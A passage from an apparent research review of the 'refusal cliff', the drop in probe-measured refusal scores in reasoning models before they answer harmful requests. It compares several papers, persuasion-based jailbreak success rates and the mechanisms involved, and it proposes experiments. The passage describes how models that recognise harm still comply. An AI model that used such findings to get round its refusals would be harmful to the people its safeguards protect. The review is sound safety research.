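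RealSafe's rare failures would be more informative. When the PAP method adds persuasive arguments, RealSafe-R1-7B still fails to refuse about 2% of the requests. If its refusal score stays high through those traces and then drops at the template, safety training has made the cliff rarer but hasn't removed it. If the score is low throughout, the arguments probably kept the model from detecting the harm.

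Swapping traces between models would help separate the effect of the text from that of the weights. A researcher could take traces that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote before giving harmful answers, feed them to RealSafe-R1-7B, and measure the refusal score at every token. If the score fell at the template in RealSafe too, the text of the trace would be enough to produce a cliff. If it stayed high, the difference would have to come from the weights that safety training changed.

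The attention heads are also easy to compare, because the two models have the same number of heads in the same layers. The weight transplants by Zong and colleagues suggest that the original suppression heads might still lower the refusal score in RealSafe, but that the MLPs outweigh them. Measuring each head's contribution on identical traces would test this. Both models should be read with the same probe as well as with their own, so that a difference between probes isn't mistaken for a difference between heads.

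### Two meanings of "model-specific"

The cliff could be specific to certain model families, so that DeepSeek's distilled models have it and Phi doesn't, whatever the prompt. Or it could occur in any model that recognises a harmful request and answers it anyway. Unsafe models would then show it more often because they comply more often.

Phi-4-Reasoning could help distinguish these two possibilities. In Ri and colleagues' main test, it complied with 47.3% of 2,500 harmful prompts, or roughly 1,180. If the cliff occurs only in certain other model families, the reasoning traces for those answers should have none, whereas if it accompanies compliance in any model, it should appear wherever Phi-4-Reasoning recognised the harm.

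The traces in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refuses provide the opposite test. They should show no cliff if it occurs only when the model complies, but some of the fall if it is a trait of the model family.

Yin and colleagues sort their curves by model, which can't show whether the cliff is general or specific to some models. Sorting the curves by outcome within each model would show this. The most useful evidence would be how high the refusal score was in mid-trace and whether it dropped during the template or declined over several sentences.

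The base model alone doesn't seem to determine whether there is a cliff. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B has one and Qwen3-Thinking has little or none, although both derive from Alibaba's Qwen models. Because the two models are from different generations and were trained differently, the comparison can't show that compliance explains the difference.

### Whether the findings conflict

The cliff is a pattern in the refusal score, which is a probability from a probe. The valley is in the Fisher ratio, which compares traces that end differently. The onset collapse is in the projection, which measures how far a hidden state points along another model's refusal vectors. A fall in one of these quantities need not appear in the others.

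Suppose the average refusal score is 0.9 for traces that end in refusal and 0.7 for traces that end in compliance, and that these averages later fall to 0.3 and 0.1. Both have dropped by 0.6, but they are still 0.2 apart. If the variance is 0.01 in each group at both points, the Fisher ratio of the scores is 0.2²/(0.01 + 0.01), or 2, before and after the drop. The next table adds two more made-up cases with the same variances and equal numbers of traces in each group.

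| Case | Refusing traces | Complying traces | Average of all traces | Fisher ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups fall | 0.9 → 0.3 | 0.7 → 0.1 | 0.8 → 0.2 | 2 → 2 |
| The groups merge | 0.9 → 0.8 | 0.7 → 0.8 | 0.8 → 0.8 | 2 → 0 |
| Only complying traces fall | 0.9 → 0.9 | 0.8 → 0.1 | 0.85 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 32 |

When the scores of the refusing and complying traces merge, the Fisher ratio drops to zero with no change in the average score, so a model can have a refusal valley and a high plateau at the same time. When only the complying traces' scores fall, the average has a cliff but the Fisher ratio rises. A cliff that depended on the outcome would therefore look like the end of a valley, where the two groups move apart again.

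The refusal cliff can't be the rise that Ri and colleagues observed, because that rise comes before the template. Their ratio also covers the whole hidden state, with every entry rescaled to the same variance. The probe measures only one direction among thousands, so a large change along that direction might barely affect the ratio.

The same arithmetic can reconcile the onset collapse with Ri and colleagues' finding that the first token's hidden state predicts the answer. Suppose a model's projection falls at the first token from 9 to 3 in traces that end in refusal, and from 7 to 1 in traces that end in compliance. The refusal signal drops by 6 in both groups, so the gap between them stays at 2 and a probe can tell them apart as well as before. Nobody has published projections separated by outcome, so this is only a possible explanation.

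The prompts differ too. Most of Ri and colleagues' harmful prompts are disguised requests. Yamaguchi and colleagues' sentence experiments use only prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with. For these prompts, the standard deviation of the model's scores was at least 0.43 across all answers, but at most 0.03 among answers that followed the same trace. If every answer scored either 0 or 1, a standard deviation of 0.43 would mean that about a quarter of the answers differed from the majority.

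### The middle of the trace in the distilled models

One disagreement remains that differences in model or stage of the trace can't explain. Yin and colleagues interpret the high mid-trace scores of the two small DeepSeek models as a strong intention to refuse. In *First Token Matters*, the 8B model's refusal signal has already fallen by that stage, and it stays lower than when the model starts with the learned safety token. When Yamaguchi and colleagues resampled the 8B model's traces, a single opening sentence sometimes made nearly every continuation end in a harmful answer.

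The measurements may all be correct, since a refusal signal can be high compared with the same model's signal on harmless prompts but low compared with a chat model's signal on harmful ones. But a model can't have lost its readiness to refuse at the first token and also keep it until the template.

The results with empty traces somewhat favour Yin and colleagues. The 8B model gave almost no harmful answers to direct requests in that test, so it seems ready to refuse at the start, at least if it has to answer immediately. That readiness could last until the template or disappear after a few sentences of reasoning.

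To help find out, researchers could force the model to answer partway through traces that end in harmful answers. They could also measure the refusal score and the projection at each point where they cut the trace, to see which better predicts the forced answers.

### Limits of coverage

All the models in these experiments have open weights, and most date from 2025. The largest model that anyone has explicitly matched to one of the four patterns is Qwen3-32B, in which Ri and colleagues found a valley. They warn that much larger models might behave differently, although they cite earlier work showing that size alone doesn't make a model reliably safe. Yamaguchi and colleagues similarly note that safety research relies heavily on open distilled models and that the findings may not carry over to models trained in other ways.

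The four papers include no closed frontier models. Outside researchers can't apply a refusal probe to such a model because they can't access its hidden states, though the company that develops it could. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method of selecting training data also requires internal access, and they leave it to future work to develop a version that doesn't.

Some models also need a different definition of where the cliff occurs. GPT-OSS-20B ends its reasoning by switching from an analysis channel to a final-answer channel, which it marks with different tokens from the closing tag and line breaks that DeepSeek uses. A drop at those markers would be good evidence that the cliff doesn't depend on DeepSeek's particular tokens.

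### The state of replication

By October 2026, no independent replication of the refusal cliff had been found, nor had any published reviews or later version of the paper. The paper's ethics statement refers to the code of ethics of ICLR, a machine learning conference, which suggests that Yin and colleagues submitted the paper there.

In later work, neither Ri and colleagues nor *First Token Matters* reports an attempt to reproduce the cliff, and Yamaguchi and colleagues don't cite the finding. The closest result to a second measurement is the valley in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

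Replication should be feasible because the models and prompts are public. The code is available according to the abstract of Yin and colleagues' paper, but will be released upon publication according to the reproducibility statement. Anyone working from the paper alone would have to choose, among other things, which benchmark to plot and which size of Qwen3-Thinking to test.

They would also have to decide how to measure the drop. Yin and colleagues subtract the final refusal score from the average plateau score in their introduction, but from the highest score in their section on data selection. For a trace that averages 0.70 on the plateau, peaks at 0.95 and ends at 0.10, the drop would be 0.60 by the first definition and 0.85 by the second.
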